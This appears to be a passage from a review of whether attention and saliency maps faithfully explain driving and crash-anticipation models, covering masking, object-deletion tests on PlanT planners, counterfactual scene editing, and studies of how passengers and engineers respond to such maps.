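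Masking a region shows only how the model performs without it, even if the fill is perfect. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking a path inside a model measures the harm from losing that path, not whether the model normally uses it. The paper also replaces internal features with those from a matched input. For the junction, a researcher could use features from a nearly identical clip in which the cyclist is riding away. If the risk score fell, this would suggest that the cyclist's direction mattered, which a blank patch could not show.

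### Why masking is harder in video

A model can detect the same object in many frames of a video. At the junction, the cyclist comes into view at frame 20. If a researcher masks the cyclist only at frame 30, a recurrent model still has a summary of the ten earlier frames in which the cyclist was visible. The risk score might hardly change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the cyclist didn't affect it.

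*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) describes the same problem for whole frames. Neighbouring frames contain overlapping evidence, so ranking them one at a time can give noisy or unstable results. The paper's method instead looks for a set of frames that is enough to support the model's decision. It replaces each removed frame with an earlier frame that it kept, so the video stays the same length and the model receives only real frames.

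In crash anticipation, this fill can make a lower risk score hard to interpret. If frames 25 to 40 all become copies of frame 24, the cyclist stays in view, but everything in the scene stops moving. The score might then fall because the model relied on the later frames, or because it treated the frozen picture as stationary traffic.

A mask has to move with an object to hide it throughout a clip. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) presents a mask that changes shape to follow the estimated motion in the video. The method's sensitivity maps became fragmented when the researchers randomized the network's weights, so it passes that sanity check. But a moving mask may still reveal a cyclist to the network, because the masked area has roughly a cyclist's outline and crosses the road at a cyclist's speed.

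Results are mixed on whether attention in video models is faithful. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (2022) tests models that estimate the colour of the light in a video. All the attention models failed, while maps of the models' confidence in different parts of each frame passed.

*Disentangling Where and When* (2026) reports more encouraging results for methods designed around masking. Its method produces a map of the important regions and separately selects the important frames. Removing the selected frames lowered the model's confidence far more than removing frames selected by rival methods. On one dataset, though, keeping only the selected frames, about 22% of the total, didn't preserve the prediction.

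Selecting frames separately also revealed a possible fault in the model. For clips of someone washing something, the method kept an average of only 0.8 frames out of 8, yet the model's confidence stayed at about 90%. The model may be recognizing a sink rather than the act of washing. A high risk score from a single frame would be just as suspect in an anticipation model, because one frame can't show whether the cyclist and the car are on course to collide. Researchers could check this in a simulator by rendering the whole clip again without the cyclist, which leaves no gap in the image.

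## Does the output change when the highlighted object is removed?

Masking part of a video leaves a gap, and whatever fills the gap can affect the model's output. Some planners avoid this problem because they receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Each car or cyclist is a box with a position, direction and size, so a researcher can remove a cyclist by deleting one entry. These planners also give attention weights to whole objects rather than regions of an image.

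### Driving with one visible vehicle

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a planner of this kind for the driving simulator CARLA. PlanT receives the nearby vehicles and the route as boxes and predicts the car's next four waypoints. It learned by imitating a rule-based expert program that also has access to what the other vehicles are about to do. A transformer combines the boxes, and one extra token collects the information used to calculate the waypoints. Renz and colleagues added up this token's attention weights for each vehicle across all layers and heads, and treated the total as the vehicle's relevance.

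To test the ranking, they let the expert drive while it could see only one vehicle, the one PlanT attended to most at that moment. The relative filtered driving score is the expert's driving score under this restriction, as a percentage of its score when it sees everything. (The driving score rewards completing the route and penalizes collisions and other infractions.)

| The one vehicle the expert could see | Relative filtered driving score |
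|---|---|
| The one with the most attention from PlanT | 96.82% |
| The one whose removal most changed the output of PlanCNN, another planner | 82.83% |
| The nearest one | 29.13% |

The expert brakes for one vehicle at a time, so one well-chosen vehicle is nearly all it needs. The nearest vehicle is often the wrong choice. In one scene, two nearby cars were pulling away quickly, and PlanT's attention was highest on a more distant car that it would have hit without braking.

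The score shows that PlanT's attention tends to fall on the vehicle that matters to the expert, but not that PlanT's own waypoints depend on that vehicle, because the expert does the driving and PlanT's input never changes. Suppose PlanT attended mostly to the cyclist at the junction but calculated its waypoints from the van. The expert would see the cyclist, brake in time and earn a high score, even though the attention weights would be a false explanation of PlanT's waypoints.

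PlanCNN's result supports this reading. PlanCNN takes as input an image drawn from the same boxes, and Renz and colleagues ranked vehicles by removing each one and measuring how far PlanCNN's waypoints moved. This ranking measures fairly directly what PlanCNN's output depends on, yet it scored 14 points lower than the ranking from PlanT's attention. A likely reason is that PlanCNN sometimes reacts to the wrong vehicle. An accurate ranking then places that vehicle high, and the expert, which relies on the ranking, drives badly. This test, like a comparison with gaze, can therefore give a low score to a ranking that accurately reflects a flawed planner.

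### Deleting every object in 80,000 scenes

In *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran the missing test, comparing a planner's attention to each object with that object's effect on the same planner's output. They used the updated planner from *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025). It also receives pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and construction obstacles as input. It outputs eight waypoints, two of which set the car's speed, and 20 path points a metre apart, which set the steering.

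Lusvarghi and Gozalvez generated more than 80,000 scenes in two CARLA towns. In each scene they deleted one object at a time, ran PlanT 2.0 again and calculated the object's relevance:

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed, and ADE (average displacement error) is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. Because R is the larger of the two numbers, an object can be relevant by making the car either slow down or steer differently.

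The values 2.0 and 1.5 are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's output changes somewhat when the objects in the same scene are listed in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at the 99th percentile, so only one reordering in a hundred changes the speed by more than 2.0 m/s.

Suppose PlanT 2.0 plans a speed of 6.0 m/s at the junction, and the scene also contains a parked car and a distant car. The numbers in this example are invented.

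| Object deleted | New speed | Δv / 2.0 | Path shift | ADE / 1.5 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 8.6 m/s | 1.3 | 0.3 m | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Parked car | 6.0 m/s | 0 | 1.8 m | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Van | 6.8 m/s | 0.4 | 0.3 m | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Distant car | 6.0 m/s | 0 | 0.15 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The cyclist is relevant because the car would go faster without them, and the parked car is relevant because the car steers around it. The van and the distant car are not relevant.

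### Turning attention weights into a list of objects

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, so there are 64 sets of weights to combine. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways of doing it:

- Last averages the heads in the final layer and ignores the other layers.
- Sum adds the weights from every head and layer, as Renz and colleagues did.
- Rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices together to trace how information travels from an object to the output. It first adds an identity matrix to each, because some information skips the attention step.

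Adding and multiplying attention weights can rank objects differently. If the van has a weight of 0.6 in one layer and 0.1 in another, and the cyclist has 0.3 in both, adding puts the van ahead, 0.7 to 0.6, but multiplying puts the cyclist ahead, 0.09 to 0.06. This example is simplified, because Rollout multiplies whole matrices. Rollout therefore gives higher scores to objects with steady attention throughout the network, while Sum can give a high score to an object with a strong peak in a few heads.

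The researchers then rank the objects by attention score and divide each score by the next one down. At the first ratio above a threshold β, they count the higher-scoring object in that pair, and every object ranked above it, as highlighted. If no ratio exceeds β, no object counts as highlighted.

In the invented example, the attention scores are 0.40 for the van, 0.30 for the cyclist, 0.25 for the parked car and 0.10 for the distant car. The ratios between consecutive scores are 1.33, 1.2 and 2.5. With β at 1.1, the method cuts off the list after the van, so it picks only one object, the wrong one. With β at 2.0, it cuts off the list after the parked car and picks three objects, including both relevant ones. Changing β therefore changes how well attention seems to identify the relevant objects, even though the planner and its weights are the same.

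### What the attention weights missed

Recall is the share of relevant objects that the attention method picks, and precision is the share of its picks that are relevant. Last did worst on both. Sum had the highest recall, and Rollout was more precise. The table shows the results for Sum, with β set to 1.1 for recall and 2.0 for precision. These settings gave its best overall result on each measure, and no single setting achieved both.

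| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object picked | Precision, two objects picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, single lane | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Junction, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

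Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 learned to attend to the car ahead. The expert it imitates sets its speed partly by its distance from the vehicle in front and their relative speed. On a single-lane straight road, that vehicle is the only one likely to matter, so recall is nearly perfect. But a car ahead that is moving at the same speed as the model's own car may have no effect on the plan, which would explain the low precision.

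In one junction scene, PlanT 2.0 attended most to a vehicle directly ahead that was leaving the junction. Deleting that vehicle hardly changed the plan, which depended on another vehicle crossing the car's path. The attention method didn't identify this second vehicle, so an attention map of the scene would be plausible but unfaithful.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Someone could test it by training the same planner on an expert that uses a different rule for speed and checking whether attention moves away from the car ahead.

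Gerstenecker and colleagues give other evidence that PlanT 2.0 learned patterns from its training scenes. When they deleted the cones from a construction site and left the warning sign, the planner no longer steered around the obstacle. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, it steered as if the site were still in its own lane. They also rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, because in training the expert only started to turn out when the road was clear. An attention map over the surrounding objects cannot show that the planner was relying on the car's angle.

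### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects is close to the 50% maximum for a method that picks only one object. With β at 1.1, the method usually picks only the top object, because the cutoff falls just after it unless the top two scores are within 10% of each other. If it always picked exactly one, a recall of 48.6% would mean that the most attended object was relevant in about 97% of those scenes. The second relevant object might have ranked second, which could be checked by reporting how often the two relevant objects took the top two places.

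Low precision may also come from scenes where no object is relevant, such as a quiet road, rather than from attention to the wrong object. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez calculate recall only on scenes with at least one relevant object, but a scene with none can still lower precision. Attention weights add up to 1, so one object can easily stand out even when no object affects the plan. Whatever the cause, someone who took the highlighted object as the reason for the plan would usually be wrong.

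The attention score adds the weights from two waypoints and 20 path points, so steering can easily dominate it. An object that only makes the car slow down might get a low score even if the two waypoints attend to it strongly. The relevance formula, by contrast, considers the effects on speed and steering separately and takes the larger one.

The noise floors are high, too. A change of 2.0 m/s is about 7 km/h, which could determine whether a car hits a cyclist. An object whose removal changes the speed by 1.9 m/s counts as irrelevant, so highlighting it counts as a false alarm. Lower floors would probably raise precision, but would also add relevant objects that attention might not highlight. Running each scene in many random orders and averaging the results could reduce the noise. If the variations are independent, 25 orders would cut it to about a fifth, or roughly 0.4 m/s.

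None of these objections shows that the attention weights are reliable at junctions. Even with a single relevant object and the setting most favourable to recall, the method missed that object about 15% of the time.

This result seems to conflict with VLG-Drive, whose attention weights passed a masking test, but the planners and tests differ. VLG-Drive's decoder has three layers, and its test replaced dozens of image cells at once. PlanT 2.0 mixes information between objects over eight layers, so by the final layer the van's token may also carry information about the cyclist. That could explain why the final layer's weights were the worst guide.

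It's harder to say what the result means for accident anticipation, because PlanT 2.0 receives exact boxes from a simulator, while an anticipation model has to work from video. The scenes also show ordinary traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that PlanT 2.0 trained only on successful drives and tends to carry on as normal when a collision is imminent. Deleting a cyclist the car is about to hit might therefore leave its plan unchanged.

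### When two objects give the same reason to stop

Deleting one object at a time, like masking one region at a time, can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same output. *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) gives the example of a driver who stops behind a car at a red light and would still stop for the light if the car weren't there.

Suppose a planner's speed is 0 when the car or the light is present and 8 m/s when neither is. Deleting only the car leaves the speed at 0, so the car's R is 0, and the same goes for the light. Deleting both raises the speed by 8 m/s, which gives an R of 4. A test that deletes one object at a time would count an attention map that highlights the car as wrong, although the car is a good reason to stop.

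One remedy is to delete the objects in every possible order and average the effect of each. If the car is deleted first, nothing changes, and deleting the light then adds 8 m/s. In the other order, deleting the car adds the 8 m/s. Each object's average effect is 4 m/s, so both count as relevant with an R of 2. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of objects, since 20 objects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

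Deleting one vehicle at a time can miss redundant causes. In one of Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's scenes, two slow vehicles block both lanes. Deleting either opens a lane, so both are relevant. If another slow vehicle were just ahead of each, deleting any one of the four might change very little, and all four could appear irrelevant. Queues like this are common in traffic, so some of the false alarms in the study may be redundant causes. Deleting groups of vehicles in a sample of scenes would show how many.

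### Which object made the driver stop?

DROID applies removal to real dashcam video, but it tries to identify why the human driver stopped. It extends *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020), which defines risky objects as those that influence the driver's behaviour. Li and colleagues trained a model on Honda's recordings of real drives to predict from about seven seconds of video whether the driver would stop or go. For a clip where the driver stops, they remove the tracked vehicles and pedestrians one at a time from every frame, running the model again after each removal. The predicted reason for stopping is the object whose removal most increases the score for "go".

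Li and colleagues remove an object by making the image layers skip the pixels inside its box and by dropping it from the model's internal graph of road users. To get the model used to missing objects, during training they randomly removed road users from clips where the driver kept going. They assumed that these drivers would also have kept going with one fewer road user around.

They tested the method on 630 frames in which human annotators had marked the object that made the driver stop. The scores are percentages of correct choices, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the chosen box must match the marked one:

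| How the object is chosen | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Attention weights in Li and colleagues' model | 25.0 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 57.4 |
| Removal in the same model | 32.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

The gaze predictor, trained on BDD-A, was barely better than chance except in congestion. Li and colleagues noticed that its maps tended to highlight the vanishing point. In congestion, the car ahead is often near that point, so the maps can highlight it by coincidence.

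Attention and object removal worked equally well in congestion but differed elsewhere, which fits the results for PlanT 2.0. Attention is enough to identify the car ahead when it is the reason to stop, but removal works better when something comes from the side.

Even removal was right only about 13% of the time for pedestrians. Detected vehicles outnumber pedestrians by about 17 to 1 in the data, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model learned to rely on vehicles. If so, removal may have correctly shown that the model wasn't using the pedestrian. As with the danger boxes in the BADAS evaluation, a low score could mean either a bad explanation or a bad model.

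To study which objects a driver should watch, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) showed 188 licensed drivers short overhead videos from CARLA and asked them to mark everything they would watch out for if they took over the car (*Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*). They counted an object as important if at least three people marked it.

Gupta and colleagues then removed each vehicle from the input of a planner called LAV by deleting its laser-scanner points, and measured how far the waypoints moved. They also calculated whether a vehicle would come dangerously close to the car if it stopped suddenly, sped up or changed lanes. They scored each ranking by average precision, here for important objects instead of crash warnings:

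| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Removal and changes of motion together | 0.710 |
| Distance from the car | 0.630 |
| Changes of motion alone | 0.621 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Removal alone | 0.466 |

Removal alone did badly because people also mark vehicles that aren't affecting the car yet. A lorry in the next lane may have no influence on the current plan, but a sensible driver watches it in case it moves over. This mismatch doesn't count against removal as a test of a model, because the objects the planner is using now differ from those a driver should watch.

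Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this study as evidence that attention can accurately show which objects are relevant to safety. The evidence is weak, since PlanT's attention did worse than ranking objects by distance. Distance had been by far the worst method in Renz and colleagues' test, where the expert needed to see only the vehicle it had to brake for.

### Changing the scene until the decision flips

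Deleting objects can't show that a decision depended on the road being empty. A researcher has to add or move objects to find such reasons.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *OCTET*, automate this search. Their image generator represents a street scene as up to 40 movable blobs, each with a position, a size and an appearance. Given a photograph and a classifier that decides whether the car can, say, turn left, the method looks for a nearby scene that gets the opposite answer. It minimizes

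decision loss + λ × (total change in the blobs)

The decision loss falls as the classifier moves towards the opposite answer. The other term penalizes the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes, which favours altering a few objects over slightly altering all of them. In one example, the classifier switched from allowing a left turn to forbidding it when the parked cars on the left moved closer. In another, adding brake lights to a different vehicle made a classifier output "stop", which Zemni and colleagues hadn't expected.

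They also tested whether people would notice a planted fault. They trained a classifier so that a car on the left could affect its decision about turning right, then showed 40 people some of its decisions. Half of the participants also saw the edited scenes. In that group, 65% mentioned the left side when describing how the classifier worked, compared with none of the others. The group that saw the edited scenes also correctly predicted 70% of the classifier's decisions on new images, compared with 52.5% for the other group.

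An edited scene shows one change that would flip the decision, but what changed may not be the reason for the original decision. If moving the van closer changes a classifier's decision to "stop", the classifier can respond to vans, but it may have ignored this one in its original position. The method also edits the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, so the test omits details the generator fails to reproduce.

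### Erasing road users from real video

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used inpainting to remove each detected object in turn from 210 frames of the nuScenes driving dataset, producing 3,062 image pairs. They ran the planner Alpamayo 1 on both images in each pair and measured how far its average path moved.

Some results make sense. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Cars, people and traffic lights most often had the largest effect in a scene, although in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

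The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo 1 generates paths partly at random, and when Panda and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank. About 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues infer that the planner's output rarely depends on a single object. Random variation could produce the same pattern, and it would also explain the tennis racket's ranking, because some object has to come first in every scene. Running the unedited frame with different seeds would give a noise floor like the one for PlanT 2.0, and only objects whose removal changes the path by more than that should count as relevant.

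Larger objects had larger effects. The top-ranked objects covered about 39,000 pixels on average and the second-ranked ones about 14,000. Large objects are often close to the car, so this may reflect sensible driving. But removing them also repaints more of the image. Repainting an equal area of empty road would show how much that matters. The planner also received a single still image with its other cameras blanked out, so it had no video to judge motion from.

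Removing an object can leave traces of it, so *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes edits where, for example, a car is gone but the red glare of its tail lights remains. Objects involved in a crash are even harder to remove. *VOID* (2026) reports that existing video editors produce implausible results when the removed object had collided with something, because the other object's movement no longer has a cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits still camera images instead, adding and removing pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs.

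The closest test to accident anticipation is by Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, who edited 207 real crash clips and stopped each edit before the impact. She showed five-second stretches to six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and asked whether they would issue a warning. Each clip had five versions:

- the original
- a re-encoded copy
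- a copy from the video editor with instructions to change nothing
- a copy with the road user involved in the crash in a different colour
- a copy without that road user

The main comparison is between the recoloured and erased versions. The editor repaints the same region in both, changing a median of 45% of the pixels in the road user's box when recolouring and 44% when erasing, so a difference in warnings is unlikely to come from the repainting alone. This controls for repainting much better than comparing an edited clip with an untouched one.

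Half a second before impact, erasing the road user lowered the models' warning rates by 16.4 to 62.3 percentage points. In one clip, all six models warned about a motorcyclist, and none did once the motorcyclist was erased. Two people checked 100 of the edited clips for failed removals. Warning rates fell by 17.3 to 76.5 points in the clips where the removal had worked, but did not fall where it had failed. So these models' warnings often depend on the road user involved in the coming crash, though much more in some models than in others.

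Some models kept warning after the object was cleanly removed. They may have been reacting to the rest of the scene, or they may warn too readily. Claude Opus 5.5 warned on 57% of clips a second before the annotated start of the hazard, compared with 25% for people. None of the five versions removes a different road user, so it is unclear whether warnings drop because the road user in the crash is gone or just because the road is emptier.

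Vasileva measured warnings rather than attention maps, but the edited clips could test maps too. If removing the motorcyclist stops a model from warning, a faithful map of the original clip should usually highlight the motorcyclist.

However, erasing a road user leaves the driver's reaction in the clip. If the driver braked or swerved to avoid the motorcyclist, the camera still lurches, and a model could warn because of that movement. The motorcyclist would then affect the warning only through the driver's reaction, and a heat map couldn't mark the movement at any particular spot because it shifts the whole picture.

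## What do people conclude from being shown such maps?

Testing a heat map by erasing an object and rerunning the model takes time and access to the model. A passenger has neither, and an engineer with thousands of clips will often just look at the maps. What people conclude from looking therefore matters, even though looking can't show whether a map is faithful.

### Which map looks more human?

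Xia and colleagues tested how convincing their BDD-A model's predicted gaze maps were. In each of 462 trials, an online participant watched a driving clip unaltered, then watched it with the predicted map and with viewers' recorded gaze, in random order, and picked the map closer to where a good driver would look. The 20 participants picked the predicted map 41% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if nobody could tell the two kinds of map apart.

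Xia and colleagues call the predictions nearly indistinguishable from real gaze, which slightly overstates the result. Participants chose the predictions in 41% of trials, about four standard errors below half if the trials were independent, so they tended to prefer the real maps. When asked the same question about gaze from actual driving and laboratory gaze, they chose the driving gaze even less often, in 29% of 736 trials.

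Ke and colleagues asked people directly whether a map came from a human. They mixed 60 recorded gaze maps with 60 maps from their DualGaze-VLM system and showed each one beside the original scene to 20 people, which gave 2,400 judgements. People judged the generated maps to be human 88.22% of the time, but the real ones only 55.86% of the time. (The paper's abstract describes the first figure as a share of evaluators, but it is a share of judgements.)

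If people couldn't tell the two kinds of map apart, those percentages would be about equal. The 32-point gap means that people could see a difference but mostly read it the wrong way round. Only about a third of their answers were right, fewer than they would get by guessing.

The instructions probably contributed to this, because Ke and colleagues told people to judge whether a map fitted the "cognitive logic" of a real driver. Real drivers glance at shopfronts and trees, but a network trained on many people's gaze tends to leave out glances that follow no pattern. Its maps are therefore tidier than maps of real gaze, and closer to most people's idea of careful driving.

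These ratings measure how plausible the maps seem. They aren't a good guide to where people look, since real gaze did so badly. They also can't show what a driving model uses, because neither test involved a driving model.

### Showing passengers what the car sees

An automated car can show its passengers which objects it has recognized, for example by colouring in cars and pedestrians on a windscreen display. It can also show where it is attending. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested both displays on real roads, separately and together, shown either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had recognized improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety, usability and situational awareness without adding to their mental workload.

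Two of the same researchers later concluded in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) that such displays build trust and awareness better than "abstract attention heatmaps". They think passengers need to know what the car is doing more than why.

A likely reason is that passengers can check a recognition display by looking out of the window. Colley and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that colouring in recognized objects lets users see when the car mislabels a pedestrian or keeps changing how it labels something, and adjust their trust. In their simulation study with 32 people, an augmented-reality version of this display reduced mental workload. Passengers can't check an attention map this way, because nothing outside the window shows what the model should be attending to.

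*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) explains that the on-road study relied on a "wizard", a hidden person who drives while passengers believe the car is driving itself. This is a reasonable way to study passengers, since *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison that found no significant difference between people's reactions to a hidden driver and to real automation. But the attention display could not have shown why the car braked, because a person made that decision. Passengers still trusted the car more when they saw what it had recognized, so increased trust is not evidence that a display accurately reflects whatever controls the car.

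More explanation can also mean more work for the user. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou studied explanations at different levels of detail in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022). Explanations that described what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the most trust, but also a higher mental workload. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that passengers in the on-road study preferred explanations in risky moments to constant explanations.

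Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that the timing of explanations should also depend on what the driver has already seen. When a car slows for a pedestrian, highlighting the pedestrian only adds clutter if the driver is already watching them, but it could prevent a crash if the driver has missed them. They also cite a review of 59 studies, which found that developers usually decide what explanations contain, with little involvement from users.

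### When the explanation is wrong but the driving is fine

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested how passengers react to mistaken explanations. The explanations were spoken, so the results may not carry over fully to heat maps. Thirty-nine people each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator, in varying order. On one ride, the car hid any recognition errors by calling every vehicle a "vehicle" and every pedestrian a "road user". On the other two, its explanations were specific enough to reveal errors, such as calling a car a van or saying it was moving because the traffic light was off when the light was actually green.

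The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. After each one, passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

| Explanations | Noticeably wrong | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the explanations had many errors than when they had few. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in wanting to take over is not. The quality of the driving didn't change, so the passengers were evidently judging the car partly by its explanations.

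It is sensible to trust a car less when it misidentifies half of what it describes, because it may well make a dangerous mistake later. But passengers can only judge a car this way if its explanations reveal its errors. Passengers felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right, even though the vague ones would have been the same however badly the car had recognized its surroundings. This gives a company that wants calm passengers a reason to keep its explanations vague.

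A heat map trained to match human gaze could have much the same effect as a vague explanation. It would highlight a cyclist whether or not the driving model had detected them, so a passenger couldn't tell from the map if the model had missed the cyclist.

### Can engineers find faults with maps?

Engineers have more time than passengers to study a map and usually know more about models. A faithful map should help them find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it.

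In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave a classifier a shortcut by training it on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown only sky or bamboo, with no animal, the classifier still chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. Attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds, so anyone who looked at them could see evidence of the shortcut.

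They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. These are the median ratings for three attribution methods:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
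| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the model that relied on the background got the same median rating as the normal one. With all three methods, most testers noticed that the background-reliant model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, which someone who knows dogs can do without a map.

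These testers saw pictures that contained the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues considered an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays and dog pictures with one of three planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model used its shortcut, they added the tag, stripes or blur to pictures the model had put in another class. They counted the model as faulty if this switched its answer to the class linked to the shortcut more than 85% of the time.

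In the accompanying study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged whether a dog-breed model was ready for use. The researchers warned one of two groups that the model might rely on shortcuts. Some people saw attribution maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. Without a warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the model's reliance on a shortcut. With a warning, attribution maps still didn't help. The only method that did measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance, and it helped only when the shortcut was visible.

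A map can only highlight what is in the picture. If a model relies on a hospital tag, its maps for X-rays without tags may look normal. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise engineers to start with a suspected cue, choose pictures that contain it, and make maps for the answer it is supposed to trigger. For an anticipation model, that could mean choosing clips with a watermark and mapping the accident score. The engineer would still need to remove the watermark and run the model again, because attribution maps also highlighted planted cues in models that didn't use them.

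*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations made after training may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation do this. The score can show that an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, but the bamboo-forest experiment suggests that people may not act on evidence they can plainly see.

Of the three planted shortcuts, the blurred background most resembles the picture-quality problem in the Car Crash Dataset. Attribution maps were less effective at revealing it than the tag or the stripes. Blur has no outline for a bright patch on the map to highlight. Karim and colleagues' network may have relied on picture quality, but seeing its Grad-CAM maps evidently didn't lead them to check.

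In driving, the best evidence that people can find a fault for themselves comes from an experiment by Zemni and colleagues, in which edited scenes helped people notice a fault planted in a classifier. The comparison group saw neither edited scenes nor heat maps, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the two. But an edited scene shows the output changing, while people looking at a heat map have to infer that change.

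### Does a human-like map protect against blind trust?

Over-trust means relying on a system for more than it can do. *TimelyTale* gives the example of a passenger who assumes that an automated car can handle any weather and isn't prepared when it can't. The paper argues that explanations should match passengers' trust to the car's abilities, which sometimes means lowering that trust.

Designers often present attention maps as a way to help drivers rely on a system sensibly. *DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that drivers may rely on an unexplained system too much or too little. Its model generates a map of important objects and uses it to write an explanation of the scene. The map raised the explanations' BLEU score from 0.44 to 0.51, which means they became more like what a person would write. This doesn't show that drivers who read them would rely on the car more sensibly,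 and an explanation that always resembles a person's could even make over-trust worse.

A map can protect against over-trust only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 90 scenes out of 100, and its faithful map looks human-like in 81 of those 90 but in only 3 of the 10 where the model is wrong. The model is then right 96% of the time when the map looks human-like and 56% of the time when it looks odd, so a sensible user would be more careful when the map looks odd.

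If the map instead comes from a gaze predictor, it looks human-like in nine scenes out of ten whether the model is right or wrong. The chance that the model is right is 90% whatever the map looks like, so the user learns nothing from seeing it.

The user may still feel reassured. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which give no real information, had positive effects on people similar to those of real explanations. Written explanations can also accept a user's mistakes. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested LLaVA, a vision-language model, on five scenes from BDD-A. It seemed to explain the car's actions correctly when asked straightforward questions, but it gave false explanations when asked misleading ones, such as why a car is turning left when it is turning right.

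None of these experiments paired a convincing attention map with a driving model that was making a dangerous mistake. Omeiza and colleagues tested nearly the opposite by combining wrong explanations with good driving. Adebayo and colleagues did pair maps with wrong predictions, and people relied mostly on the predictions. This is only slightly reassuring for driving, because a tester can see immediately that a label is wrong, but a driver may not know that a crash warning should have sounded until it's too late.

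The worst case at the junction would be a map with a bright patch on the cyclist and a risk score of only 0.02. A driver could easily take the patch to mean that the car had noticed the cyclist and would respond, and might brake later than with no map. Researchers could test this safely in a simulator by giving some drivers the human-like map, some a faithful map and some no map, then measuring how soon each group brakes.
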